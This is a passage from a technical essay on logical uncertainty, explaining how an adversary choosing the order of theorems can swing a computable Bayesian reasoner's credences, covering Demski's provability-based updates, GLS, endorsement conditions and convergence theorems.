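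Weak non-dogmatism is less demanding, but it still guarantees that some sentence's credence can be moved up and down forever, at least when the credences are exact. Suppose instead that for every sentence s there were a theorem t such that "s and t" or "not s and t" had credence 0. An algorithm could go through the theorems until it found one of these zeros, then answer "no" if "s and t" had credence 0 and "yes" if "not s and t" did. If s is a theorem, so is "s and t", which therefore has credence above 0, and the algorithm answers "yes". If s is refutable, "not s and t" is a theorem, and the algorithm answers "no". The algorithm would always halt and separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. So there is a sentence whose credence no theorem can drive to 0 or 1, and the troll can move that credence up and down as often as he likes. *An Untrollable Mathematician*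 describes this failure to converge as "about as bad as could be".

Bayesian credences can also fail to converge without a troll. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski describes a Bayesian who considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. If the hypotheses give heads probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, each head doubles the odds of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. A fair coin produces equal numbers of heads and tails infinitely often, so the odds keep returning to 1 and then moving away. Demski explains that Bayesians generally need the truth to be among their hypotheses to be sure of converging.

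A computable reasoner with propositionally coherent credences has a similar problem with PA. Its credence in the conjunction of the first n theorems tends to 0 as n grows, so it gives credence 0 to all the theorems being true together. As it learns the theorems one by one, it approaches a possibility that it had, in effect, ruled out from the start.

In a comment under *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a reader asks whether a rule could limit the swings: whenever a theorem prover finds "x implies y", it must find "not x implies y" immediately afterwards. The reader suggests that the credence might not converge but would stay within a certain range. However, a troll can obey this rule and still push the credence as low as he likes. He can take a theorem t that the reasoner doubts given x and let y be the sentence "x implies t". Then "x implies y" is equivalent to "x implies t" and halves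 the odds, while "not x implies y" is a tautology and has no effect.

### Turning the swings into money

A troll who trades with the reasoner at the reasoner's credences can profit from every swing in them. For example, he can sell it a ticket that pays $1 if x is true for 90 cents when its credence in x is 0.90, show it theorems until its credence falls to 0.10, and then buy the ticket back for 10 cents, making a profit of 80 cents.

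| Reasoner's credence in x | The troll's trade | His total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Sells a ticket for $0.90 | $0.90, with a ticket outstanding |
| 0.10 | Buys it back for $0.10 | $0.80 |
| 0.90 | Sells another for $0.90 | $1.70, with a ticket outstanding |
| 0.10 | Buys it back for $0.10 | $1.60 |

The troll makes 80 cents in each cycle whether or not x is true, because no ticket is outstanding at the end. To move the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, the odds must fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, so seven halvings are enough, and seven doublings are enough to bring them back. While a ticket is outstanding, the troll risks only ten cents, because if somebody else proves x, he has to pay $1 on a ticket he sold for 90 cents.

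The troll can take this reasoner's money more easily by buying tickets on the theorems themselves, since anyone who is unsure of a theorem will sell a ticket on it too cheaply. If the reasoner's credence in a theorem is 1/2 or less, the troll makes at least 50 cents from that one theorem, whereas a full swing may take fourteen theorems to make 80 cents. The reasoner can lose this money even if its other credences hardly change. The profit from the swings, however, comes from bets on a sentence that nobody ever has to settle.

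Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar trade to prove that the credences of a logical inductor converge. If the price of a sentence keeps falling below p − ε and rising above p + ε, a trader can buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 2ε each time. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, 2ε equals the 80 cents that the troll makes. Their trader has to wait for the price to swing and could be left holding a ticket if the swings stopped, whereas the troll causes the swings himself. This leaves open whether losing to someone with that advantage is a sign of irrationality.

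### Which conditions matter

An uncomputable reasoner can escape the troll if it is PA-coherent, and so already certain of every theorem, but being uncomputable is not enough by itself. Suppose a programmer used a halting oracle to give the coin-tossing reasoner the right answer to every question about whether a program halts. The troll could still lower the reasoner's credence in the twin prime conjecture with theorems such as "every a equals a" and "every b equals b".

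A reasoner can also avoid this manipulation by giving up propositional coherence, but that has a serious drawback. *Logical induction incomplete* describes a simple algorithm that searches through all proofs and gives credence 1 to sentences it has proved, 0 to those it has refuted and 1/2 to everything else. If a troll shows it "x implies t", it raises only its credence in that implication to 1. Its credence in x stays at 1/2 until somebody proves or refutes x.

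Such a reasoner learns nothing about a conjecture from partial results. It also accepts bets that a truth table shows are certain to lose money. If A and B are undecidable and independent of each other, it gives credence 1/2 to each of "both true", "only A true", "only B true" and "neither true". It would therefore pay $2 for four tickets, only one of which can pay $1. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss an even simpler reasoner, which gives every sentence credence 0 until it finds a proof. It ends up with credence 1 in exactly the provable sentences, but they point out that the hard part is recognising patterns before finding proofs.

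The troll can push x towards 0 or 1 even without weak non-dogmatism. The post uses this condition to ensure that conditioning never requires dividing by 0. But "x implies t" is true whenever x is false, so its credence is at least as high as that of "not x", which is already above 0. Without the condition, though, the troll may not be able to keep swinging the credence back and forth forever. Suppose a reasoner gives credence 1/2 to the possibility that every truth-table unit is true and 1/2 to the possibility that every unit is false. The theorem "if the twin prime conjecture is true, then 0 does not equal 1" rules out the first possibility, because the conjecture and "0 equals 1" are both true there. The credence in the conjecture drops to exactly 0, and so does the credence in "0 equals 0", so the reasoner can't condition on a proof that 0 equals 0.

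This reasoner escapes endless manipulation only by becoming certain of falsehoods. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Cromwell's law, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, which says to avoid credences of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically true or false. They extend it to mathematics by requiring a proof or disproof before a reasoner assigns either credence. A Bayesian who follows this advice can still change its mind about statements it hasn't proved or disproved, but this also lets the troll move its credences in them.

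The remaining condition is that the reasoner updates by conditioning. The usual defence of conditioning is that a reasoner who plans to update in some other way would accept bets at different times that together lose money whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a diachronic Dutch book. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with three bets, the last made after the first two, that together lose two cents. Conditioning protects a reasoner from bookies who know no more than it does about what it will learn next, but not from the troll, who chooses what it will learn.

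When shown a proof of t, a reasoner can also keep conditioning, but on "PA proves t" instead of on t. Demski had already proposed this way of updating for other reasons, and Garrabrant's proof gave him the idea for an attack on it.

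## Updating on the fact that a sentence is provable

Someone who sees a proof of t learns both that t is true and that t is provable. Demski suggested conditioning on the fact that t is provable in his post *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, because he wanted a reasoner to update on new proofs in a way its earlier self would endorse.

### The second update

Demski and Garrabrant studied priors that build a theory by drawing random sentences. With these priors, a reasoner can learn a sentence either by conditioning on it or by adding it to the axioms before the random process starts. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* reports that the two methods gave different results for every prior they tried.

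Suppose the process draws only from A, "not A", B and "not B", with equal chances, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with the sentences it already has. Without axioms, each of the four combinations of truth values has credence 1/4. Conditioning on "A implies B" removes one combination, which leaves A with credence 1/3. Suppose instead that "A implies B" is an axiom from the start. The process then keeps A if it draws A first (probability 1/4), or if it draws B first and later draws A before "not A" (probability 1/8). If it draws "not B" first, it must reject A. The credence in A is therefore 3/8 rather than 1/3.

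Computable approximations to these priors also change when they find a proof, and the change did not look like conditioning. Demski calls this the second update. It worried him because a reasoner that foresees the update would expect its later self to bet at the wrong odds. This happens, for example, if its credence in A given the implication is 1/3 and it knows that a proof of the implication will move its credence in A to 3/8. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* argues that such a reasoner would rewrite itself to remove the second update.

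*Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* gives a betting version of the argument, in which a bookie takes bets on what the reasoner's theorem prover will find. Demski admits as a weakness that the bookie is supposed to know no more logic than the reasoner, yet must be able to observe facts about the prover and use them to settle bets. Demski's main justification for this extra power is that the argument needs it.

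Paul Christiano's paradox of ignorance also suggested that something was wrong. Two reasoners want to know whether every number has a certain property. Every number does, but PA cannot prove it. The reasoners share a machine that checks one number at a time and slows down as the numbers grow. The more powerful reasoner has already proved the small cases, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them and has to wait for large ones. The weaker reasoner can condition on many small cases at once, and may end up more confident that every number has the property.

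Conditioning on provability would remove this difference. A proof from the reasoner's own prover and a proof from a machine it trusts would both be evidence for the same sentence, "t is provable", and would have the same effect. Demski calls such updates naturalistic because the source of the proof makes no difference.

### A logic of provability

Logicians write □t for "PA proves t". They write ◊t for "PA does not refute t", which is short for "not □ not t". The basic logic of these symbols is GL, named after Gödel and Martin Löb. As *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014) sets it out, GL contains the laws of truth tables and the following principles:

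1. If PA proves "F implies G" and also proves F, then it proves G.
2. If PA proves F, then it proves that it proves F.
3. If PA proves "□F implies F", then it proves F (Löb's axiom).
4. Whenever F is a theorem of GL, so is □F (the rule of necessitation).

GL does not contain the principle that whatever is provable is true. PA cannot prove this principle in general, because applying it to a contradiction would prove that PA is consistent. The logic GLS adds the principle to GL in the form "□x implies x" and drops the rule of necessitation. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) shows why GLS must drop the rule. GLS proves the consistency of PA, so necessitation would give "PA proves its own consistency", which by Löb's axiom is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent".

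Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is in GL exactly when PA can prove it no matter which arithmetical sentences replace its letters. A formula is in GLS exactly when it is true no matter which arithmetical sentences replace its letters.

Demski needs GLS because □t is compatible with "not t" in GL, so a reasoner could condition on □t and still doubt t. In GLS, □t implies t, so conditioning on □t gives t credence 1. He also objects to GL's necessitation rule on the grounds that it would make a reasoner believe every true sentence is provable. This is mistaken because the rule applies only to theorems of GL, but the need for "□x implies x" is reason enough to prefer GLS.

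### Why the credences are computable

A reasoner is GLS-coherent if its credences obey the laws of probability and it assigns credence 1 to everything GLS proves. To apply GLS to a sentence of arithmetic, Demski keeps "and", "or", "not", "implies" and the provability predicate, and replaces every other part with a letter. The reasoner therefore sees more structure than the coin-tossing reasoner, but "every x equals x" and "every y equals y" are still replaced with different letters.

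An algorithm can decide what follows in this logic. The encyclopedia article *Provability Logic* explains that Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL is complete for finite trees, which means that any formula GL does not prove is false in some finite tree. Each point of a tree stands for a possible situation, and □F holds at a point if F holds at every point above it. A search through proofs and finite trees therefore always ends. For GLS, *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (2021) uses Rfn(A) for the finite set of principles "□B implies B", one for each □B that occurs in a formula A. GLS proves A exactly when GL proves that the members of Rfn(A) together imply A.

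This does not contradict recursive inseparability, because most theorems of PA depend on quantifiers that the translation hides. Arbital's *Provability logic* notes that a provability logic with quantifiers would be undecidable. It also notes that the decision problem for GL is PSPACE-complete, so the check is probably slow for long formulas.

Demski constructs a GLS-coherent prior with the same random process as his earlier prior, except that the process checks each new sentence for consistency in GLS. An algorithm can do these checks without a halting oracle. To compute the credence in a sentence s, the algorithm follows every possible series of draws until the process keeps s or "not s". The process almost certainly settles s eventually, so the algorithm can stop once the total probability of the unsettled series is below a chosen error, however small.

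The resulting reasoner is certain that PA is consistent, but it may doubt simple theorems about every number. It is also weakly non-dogmatic, because a theorem of PA is never inconsistent in GLS and so has some chance of being the first sentence drawn. Demski had not shown that the reasoner's credences would converge as it learned more proofs, and *All Mathematicians are Trollable* showed that they need not converge.

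### Halving the odds that a sentence is irrefutable

Garrabrant's attack on updating with t does not work directly against a reasoner who updates on provability. If the reasoner conditions on □(x implies t), the effect on the probability of "not x" is hard to control, because x can be false without PA proving that x implies t. Demski's troll therefore targets ◊x, the claim that PA does not refute x. If ◊x is false, PA refutes x and so proves that x implies every sentence, including t.

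The troll needs a theorem y that makes □(x implies y) doubtful given ◊x. Demski obtains one from a Lemma, which claims that if P(◊x) is above 0, some theorem y has P(◊y given ◊x) of at most 1/2. His proof begins with inseparability. The threshold 1/2 cannot separate theorems from refutable sentences, so one of two things must happen:

- Some theorem t has P(◊t given ◊x) of at most 1/2, in which case t is the required y. The post has "given ◊y" here, which is a misprint for "given ◊x".
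- Some refutable sentence c has P(◊c given ◊x) above 1/2. Then □(not c), the negation of ◊c, has credence below 1/2 given ◊x. It implies "not □c", which the post misprints as "not □x", and "not □c" is equivalent to ◊(not c). The post concludes that ◊(not c) has credence at most 1/2 as well, so that the theorem "not c" can serve as y.

The misprints are harmless, but the last inference is wrong. If one sentence implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first, so the credence in ◊(not c) may be far above 1/2.

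The Lemma is false as stated. A reasoner could be certain that PA proves only the sentences that GL can prove from their form. This reasoner thinks PA refutes very little, so it gives ◊y credence 1 for every theorem y. Its credences are computable and GLS-coherent, and mixing them 9 to 1 with Demski's prior makes them weakly non-dogmatic too. Conditional on the twin prime conjecture being irrefutable, the mixture still gives ◊y a credence of at least 0.9 for every theorem y.

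Changing the Lemma saves Demski's intended result. The troll only needs a theorem y for which P(□(x implies y) given ◊x) is at most 1/2. Suppose this credence were above 1/2 for every theorem. If c is refutable, "not c" is a theorem, so □(x implies not c) would have credence above 1/2 given ◊x. But PA cannot prove both "x implies c" and "x implies not c" unless it refutes x, which ◊x excludes. The credence for c would therefore be below 1/2, and an algorithm could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* restates Demski's result in terms of this conditional credence.

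Theorem 1 now follows for any computable reasoner that is GLS-coherent and weakly non-dogmatic. If its credence in ◊x is strictly between 0 and 1, there is a theorem t such that conditioning on □t at least halves the odds of ◊x. The troll uses "x implies y" as t. In the following example, the reasoner starts with credence 0.80 in ◊x and credence 0.40 in □(x implies y) given ◊x.

| Possibility | Before | After learning □(x implies y) |
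|---|---|---|
| PA does not refute x, and proves "x implies y" | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| PA does not refute x, and does not prove "x implies y" | 0.48 | 0 |
| PA refutes x, and so proves "x implies y" | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The odds of ◊x fall from 4 to 1.6. The new credences are still computable, GLS-coherent and weakly non-dogmatic, so the troll can repeat the step.

Two corollaries extend this result to the credence in x itself. GLS proves that x implies ◊x, because a refutable sentence is false, so the credence in x cannot exceed the credence in ◊x. By Corollary 1, the troll can therefore push the credence in x as low as he likes whenever P(◊x) is strictly between 0 and 1. Corollary 2 applies the same method to "not x" and shows that if P(□x) is strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can push the credence in x as close to 1 as he likes.

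### Why the credences need not converge

To swing a credence forever, a troll needs a sentence u for which □u and □(not u) both keep credences above 0. Demski shows that both credences start above 0 for some undecidable sentence. Otherwise, an algorithm could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

Given a sentence s, the algorithm computes the credences in □s and □(not s). If both are above 0, then s is decidable by assumption, so the algorithm can search for a proof or a refutation and is sure to find one. Otherwise it answers "yes" if only □s has credence above 0, and "no" in the remaining cases. If s is a theorem, □s is also a theorem of PA, so weak non-dogmatism gives it a credence above 0. If s is refutable, the same is true of □(not s). The algorithm therefore halts on every sentence and answers correctly for every theorem and every refutable sentence,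 which is impossible.

A similar argument shows that for some sentences s, the credences in □s and □(not s) both stay above 0 forever as the reasoner learns new theorems. Otherwise, an algorithm could follow the reasoner's updates until one of the two credences reached 0. Only the credence in □(not s) could reach 0 if s were a theorem, and only the credence in □s could if s were refutable. The algorithm would therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do. This argument assumes that a program can generate the sequence of updates and recognise when a credence is exactly 0.

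Theorem 2 uses these sentences to disrupt any such sequence of updates. The troll keeps the original theorems in order and inserts extra ones between them. At his nth turn, he takes the first n suitable sentences, halves the odds of each at least n times using Corollary 1, and then doubles them at least n times using Corollary 2. A single step can change the odds by much more than a factor of two, so n steps that raise the odds may not undo n steps that lower them. It is safer to continue until each credence has fallen below 1/n and then risen above 1 − 1/n. A sentence that stays suitable forever is included in every turn from some point on, and its credence never converges.

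The reasoner still receives every theorem in the original sequence, so the extra theorems are enough to prevent convergence. Theorem 2 does not show that every proof order has this effect. Demski hoped there might be a large class of orders for which the credences converge, though his follow-up soon cast doubt on some of the obvious candidates.

### Compared with updating on the theorem itself

Demski considers updating on t "a little worse" than updating on □t. When the reasoner conditions on t, the troll can move its credence in any sentence, as long as that credence is strictly between 0 and 1. When the reasoner conditions on □t, the corollaries also require it to be unsure whether PA refutes the sentence, or whether PA proves it. So they do not apply directly to a conjecture that the reasoner gives credence 0.5 but is certain PA cannot settle.

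The troll cannot change a GLS-coherent reasoner's credence in the consistency of PA, because every such reasoner gives it credence 1, but he can change the coin-tossing reasoner's.

The troll also has less direct control over x. Suppose that in the example above x has credence 0.05, all of it in the first row of the table. Learning □(x implies y) raises the credence in x to 0.05/0.52, or almost 0.10. That credence need not fall below 0.05 until further theorems have lowered the credence in ◊x. Conditioning on the implication itself could not have raised the credence in x.

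These differences give the reasoner little protection. If x is undecidable, the troll first makes the reasoner almost certain that PA refutes x, and later almost certain that PA proves x. The troll produces both of these false beliefs by showing the reasoner only theorems.

The motive for GLS-coherence makes this awkward. The reasoner prefers the Bayesian update because it expects that update to lead to the best decisions, and it expects this because it thinks the troll's run of theorems is very unlikely. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that we need not accept this judgement, since we can see that a simple proof search will produce such a run. A reasoner's approval of its own way of learning gives us little reason to trust it if that approval depends on a large mistake about what the reasoner will learn.

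### What an earlier self has to endorse

In June 2016, a month after publishing the theorems, Demski concluded that his argument for GLS-coherence had been wrong in two places.

One objection to Demski's argument concerns the meaning of □x. The argument requires a reasoner to believe x on the assumption that its later self has a proof of x, but GLS-coherence only guarantees that it believes x on the assumption that a proof exists. The reasoner can imagine its later self having a proof of x while □x is false, because nothing in GLS connects the output of a physical theorem prover with the arithmetical sentence □x. A designer would have to add this connection, and the reasoner's resulting trust in its own prover would not automatically extend to other provers. The updates would then lose the feature that made them naturalistic. Demski did not think the objection was fatal, but he suspected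 that the added connection might be enough without GLS.

Demski had earlier mentioned a logic that comes closer to what a reasoner observes. *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* traces it to a suggestion by Gödel in 1938. Instead of □F, the logic uses formulas of the form p:F, meaning that a particular proof p proves F. Demski thought it a good candidate for a variant of his updates, but the reasoner would still need to connect what it sees on a screen with the formula.

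The other mistake concerns endorsement. Let P be the reasoner's present credences, and let P_b be the credences its later self will have after seeing evidence b, such as a proof. Demski distinguishes the following conditions:

- Bayes-endorsement: for every sentence φ, P_b(φ) equals P(φ given b).
- Plan-endorsement: the plan that is best according to P_b is also best according to P, on the assumption that the later credences are P_b.
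- Strong plan-endorsement: on the assumption that the later credences are f, and that f gives φ the value p, the present credence in φ is p.

Strong plan-endorsement means the reasoner would adopt its later self's credences if it knew what they were. It implies plan-endorsement, because two selves with the same credences and the same goals agree about plans. Plan-endorsement does not imply strong plan-endorsement, because selves with different credences can also agree about plans. For example, if the only decision is whether to buy a ticket on A for 60 cents, credences of 0.8 and 0.9 in A lead to the same choice.

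A reasoner may trust a calculation without being able to foresee its result, so it can endorse its later self's plans even when that self's credences differ from its own conditional credences. Demski had assumed that it could not. Suppose the reasoner has credence 0.5 in A, and b is a proof that A is true exactly when a certain long computation outputs an even number. After seeing b, the later self will spend an hour partially checking the computation, which will leave it with a credence of either 0.9 or 0.1 in A. Arithmetic already determines which, but the present self cannot work it out and considers the two equally likely.

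The present self trusts the check, so its credence in A is 0.9 given that the later credence will be 0.9, and 0.1 given that it will be 0.1. Strong plan-endorsement therefore holds. Its credence in A given b alone is the average of these, 0.5. The later credence will be 0.9 or 0.1, not 0.5, so Bayes-endorsement fails.

The reasoner does not want to prevent this second update. If it forced its later self to keep a credence of 0.5, that self would refuse a ticket on A for 60 cents and gain nothing. If it lets its later self update, there is an even chance that the check raises the credence to 0.9, making the ticket worth an expected 30 cents more than its price. Otherwise the later self refuses the ticket. Allowing the update is therefore worth 15 cents on average.

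According to Demski, strong plan-endorsement implies Bayes-endorsement when the reasoner is certain how its later self will react to b. The later self must also remember b, because a self that ignored all evidence would keep its old credences. The present self could foresee those credences and trust them completely, even though they differed from its own credences given b.

The requirement that led Demski to GLS-coherence was therefore stronger than his argument could support. To make the update on proofs Bayesian, he had given up almost every other good property that researchers wanted from logical uncertainty. He now suggested that a very simple prior might be enough, provided it had strong plan-endorsement of a good way of updating, which need not be conditioning.

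Another of his original motives still applies after this change of mind. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* describes a puzzle in which a near-perfect predictor bets on the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is 1, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had the digit been 0. Someone who thinks the two digits are equally likely expects to gain $4,950 by being willing to pay, while someone who has already calculated that the digit is 0 will refuse. Before doing the calculation, a reasoner would therefore not want its later self to act on the correct result, however much it trusts that result. *Open problem* still asks for a computable prior that knows only a fixed set of logical facts and gives reasonable advice in such cases.

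## Why predicting the adversary does not help

The troll's method depends on surprising the reasoner. If the reasoner already gives t a credence of 0.99 supposing x, learning "x implies t" lowers the odds of x by only 1%. A reasoner that learned to foresee the troll's theorems might therefore be safe, because it would have little left to learn from them. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski hoped that a successful troll would need more computing power than his victim. A designer could then protect a reasoner by giving more computing time to its credences than to its theorem prover. Demski thought this unlikely, and on 20 May 2016 he published an argument against it, in which one fixed and very simple troll defeats every reasoner of the kind he had studied.

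### A troll with a fixed script

This troll never looks at the reasoner's credences. He has a program that lists all the theorems of PA as y₁, y₂, y₃, ..., and he shows the reasoner "x implies y₁", then "x implies y₂", and so on. The order of the list does not matter as long as every theorem comes up eventually.

Demski wrote out the argument for a reasoner that updates on provability. The version below is a reconstruction for the simpler reasoner that conditions on the theorems themselves and has computable, propositionally coherent credences. Its credence in x can be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

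Each implication removes the part of the credence in x where yₙ is false and leaves the credence in "not x" alone. After n steps, the odds of x are therefore

P(x and y₁ and ... and yₙ) / P(not x).

The numerator can only fall as n grows, so if it did not tend to 0, it would level off at some value L above 0 and be below 2L after some number N of steps. If the reasoner's credence in any theorem y, given x and the first N theorems, were 1/2 or less, the numerator would drop below L once the script reached y, which is impossible. So every theorem would have a credence above 1/2 given x and the first N theorems. This is impossible for computable and propositionally coherent credences, by recursive inseparability. The numerator therefore tends to 0, and so do the odds of x.

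The argument doesn't require anyone to know N. Some program would have the right N built in, and it would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. If an algorithm can only approximate the credences, we can choose N so that the numerator is below 1.5L, which gives theorems credences above 2/3 and refutable sentences credences below 1/3.

The sentence x may even be a theorem. When the script reaches x, the troll says "x implies x", a tautology that does not establish x. His other sentences cannot establish x either, because all of them are true if x is false. The reasoner's credence in x still sinks towards 0 and stays low until somebody shows the reasoner a proof of x.

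To raise the reasoner's credence in x, the troll reads out "not x implies y₁", "not x implies y₂" and so on. To move it up and down repeatedly, he has to watch the credence to know when to switch lists, but he no longer has to search for theorems that halve the odds.

### Good predictions that come too slowly

A reasoner can become very good at predicting this troll and still lose all its confidence in x. Suppose its odds for x start at 1 and that, given x, it assigns credence 1/2 to the first theorem, 2/3 to the second after hearing the first, then 3/4, 4/5 and so on to the later ones.

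| Theorems shown | Credence in the next theorem, given x | Credence in x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

For any particular undecidable x and script, a programmer can build a computable, propositionally coherent reasoner with these credences, after leaving out theorems that follow by truth table from x and the earlier ones. Given x, the reasoner divides its credence over which item on the list is the first false one: 1/2 for the first item, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on. These numbers add up to 1, so the reasoner gives zero credence to the possibility that every item is true.

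The reasoner can keep its credence in x from falling toward 0 only if its doubts about successive theorems shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The doubts in the table are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. The argument above shows that the sum is infinite for every computable reasoner with propositionally coherent credences, unless the reasoner gives one of the theorems credence 0 given x and the earlier theorems. In that case, its credence in x falls to 0 at once.

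The reasoner in the table could calculate in advance that hearing the first 999 sentences would take its credence in x to 0.001. It would see nothing wrong with this because, according to its credences, x is almost certainly false if all 999 sentences are true.

### The version with provability

A reasoner that updates on provability learns □(x implies yₙ) instead of "x implies yₙ". The troll's target is then ◊x, the claim that PA does not refute x. Each update multiplies the odds of ◊x by the reasoner's credence in □(x implies yₙ) given ◊x. The product of these factors is the reasoner's credence, given ◊x, that PA proves all the implications shown so far.

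To argue that this product must tend to 0, Demski imagines drawing a complete theory at random according to the reasoner's credences. If the product stayed above 0, the theory would have some chance of containing every "x implies yₙ", and also some chance of containing x. Together, x and these implications yield all the theorems of PA, and a computable random process has no chance of producing a complete and consistent theory that contains all those theorems.

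This argument has a gap, because two events can each have a positive chance but never happen together. The reasoner might give some credence to ◊x being true and all the implications being provable, but none to x also being true in that case.

The corrected version of Demski's Lemma closes this gap. At every stage, there is some theorem y for which □(x implies y) has credence at most 1/2, given ◊x and everything shown so far. By the time the script reaches y, the product has fallen by at least half, and the same then happens with another theorem, and so on. The credence in ◊x therefore tends to 0, and so does the credence in x, since it cannot be higher.

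### Why the reasoner expects to converge

These results seem to conflict with a well-known theorem about Bayesians, which Simon Huttegger explains in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) using a coin tossed forever. For any hypothesis about the infinite sequence of outcomes, with prior probability one, the Bayesian's credence in the hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false.

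The same theorem applies to a reasoner that hears the true answers to a series of mathematical questions. Its present credence in x is the average of the credences it might have after the next answer, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. So when its credence in x is 0.1, it gives at most a 1/9 chance that this credence will ever reach 0.9, and the same bound applies to a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. It therefore gives six such swings in a row a chance of less than one in 500,000, but the troll can produce any number of them whenever he likes.

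There is no contradiction, because the theorem establishes convergence only "with prior probability one". As Huttegger notes, critics have correctly pointed out that this shows only that the Bayesian expects to converge, not that it will. The Bayesian gives probability zero to the set of exceptions, and in arithmetic the true answers belong to such a set.

Any particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, and one of them has to happen, so an outcome with probability zero can be unremarkable. In arithmetic, however, the reasoner gives probability zero to the entire set of answers compatible with PA, including every possible way of settling the undecidable sentences. The reasoner is in effect certain that some theorem of PA will turn out to be false.

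This goes further than the philosopher Gordon Belot's complaint about the convergence theorem. Belot considers hypotheses that no finite run of tosses can settle, such as that the coin eventually lands the same way every time. He shows that for certain open-minded priors, the sequences on which a Bayesian fails to converge to the truth have probability zero but are typical in a topological sense, and he concludes that Bayesians are immodest to ignore them. In arithmetic, the sequence of true answers is always one of these exceptions, so a Bayesian can't reply to Belot, as a coin tosser could, that such a sequence may never come up.

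Randomness sometimes succeeds where algorithms fail, so it isn't obvious that the set should have probability zero. Levin's *Forbidden Information* gives the example of producing ever longer strings of digits that nobody can compress to half their length. No algorithm can do this, but rolling dice works very well. The paper also mentions an artificial theory R. Like PA, R has no complete consistent extension that an algorithm can list, but adding one axiom chosen at random from each pair in a list makes it complete and consistent with probability 99%.

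A reasoner could use this to resist a troll who shows it theorems of R. Suppose its credence in each sentence is the chance that the random choices make that sentence true, and it can compute these chances. Then its credence that all the theorems of R are true together is at least 0.99. If its credence in x is 0.5, its credence that x and all these theorems are true together is at least 0.49, so the odds of x never fall below 0.98, however many implications the troll reads out. Foreseeing the troll would therefore be a defence for theories like R. This defence fails for PA because, as Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved, no algorithm with access to random digits has any chance of producing a complete consistent extension of PA.

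The reasoner also cannot learn from its mistake. According to *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, it keeps regarding the troll as "extraordinarily lucky". Given x, the reasoner in the table gives only an even chance to the next 1,000 items all being correct, even after 999 correct ones. Given x, its credence that the list stays correct forever is still 0, and conditioning cannot raise it.

### Unlimited penalties

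The collapse of the odds is closely related to the "Bayesian hell" of computable forecasters. The logarithmic penalty is one bit for a credence of 1/2 in something true and two bits for a credence of 1/4. If the reasoner's forecasts of the troll's theorems, supposing x, have a total penalty of b bits, the odds of x are 2⁻ᵇ times their original value. The reasoner in the table has a total penalty of about ten bits over 999 theorems, so its odds fall by a factor of 1,000. The fixed troll succeeds because the total penalty has no limit.

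Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes*, show how soon the penalties must arrive. In a fixed ordering of all sentences, a marking of the first n as true or false is acceptable if it is consistent with PA, as the correct marking is. Following earlier work by Levin and Frank Stephan, they prove that there is a computable function f such that any computable reasoner gives all the acceptable markings of the first f(k) sentences a total credence of at most 2⁻ᵏ times a constant that depends on the reasoner. A reasoner that forecasts the first f(k) sentences therefore loses at least k bits, minus a constant. This constant may be larger for a better reasoner, but f is the same for all of them.

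The proof uses an adversary, a program that works against the forecaster. Suppose a table records whether each program outputs 0 or 1 on each input, with a blank wherever a program never produces an output. Extending PA to a complete consistent theory is essentially as hard as filling in all the blanks. The adversary is one of the programs in the table, and its behavior determines its own entries.

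In the block of the table for k = 3, the adversary controls 16 entries, which start out blank. It watches how much credence the forecaster gives to ways of filling in the block that agree with the entries so far. Whenever this reaches 1/8, the adversary fills in one of its blank entries with the value, 0 or 1, that the forecaster favours less. This rules out ways of filling in the block that held at least 1/16 of the forecaster's credence. The forecaster's total credence is 1, so this can happen at most 16 times, and the adversary never runs out of entries. The correct ways of filling in the block end up with less than 1/8 of the credence, so the forecaster's log loss is more than three bits.

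The sentence G is constructed so that its truth value is the opposite of what an algorithm predicts. The same construction works against a forecaster that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, and that forecaster loses a definite number of bits.

### What a better predictor would have to give up

Demski considers adding a powerful sequence predictor, a bounded version of Solomonoff induction, to the reasoner's prior. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that treats every program as a possible source of the data and favours short programs. A simple, fast program could generate the troll's script, so the predictor should recognise the pattern. Demski concludes that the resulting prior must be uncomputable, incoherent, or worse at predicting patterns than intended.

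A prior that gives every theorem credence 1 from the start would solve the problem, but it is uncomputable, so nobody could use it. Kurt Gödel suggested a possible way around this: new axioms might keep becoming evident to mathematicians in a way that no machine can imitate. Levin argues against this possibility. He proves that every complete consistent extension of PA shares an infinite amount of information with one particular sequence of digits, and he thinks it reasonable to assume that no physical process can create information about a specific sequence.

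Demski describes weaker prediction as a failure to converge to probability 1 on consistent patterns. This is slightly too strong, since the reasoner in the table does converge to probability 1 for the next theorem. But it can't give any credence, supposing x, to the pattern continuing forever. That is a serious weakness, because good sequence predictors normally come to expect a simple pattern to continue indefinitely.

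The third choice is incoherence. A reasoner might have credence 0.99 in the general statement "everything on the troll's list is true" but only 0.001 in the first 999 items taken together. Truth tables do not reveal the conflict, because they treat the general statement as an unanalysed unit. But believing the general statement protects the reasoner only if the reasoner also applies it to the items, and a computable reasoner with propositionally coherent credences cannot apply it to all of them.

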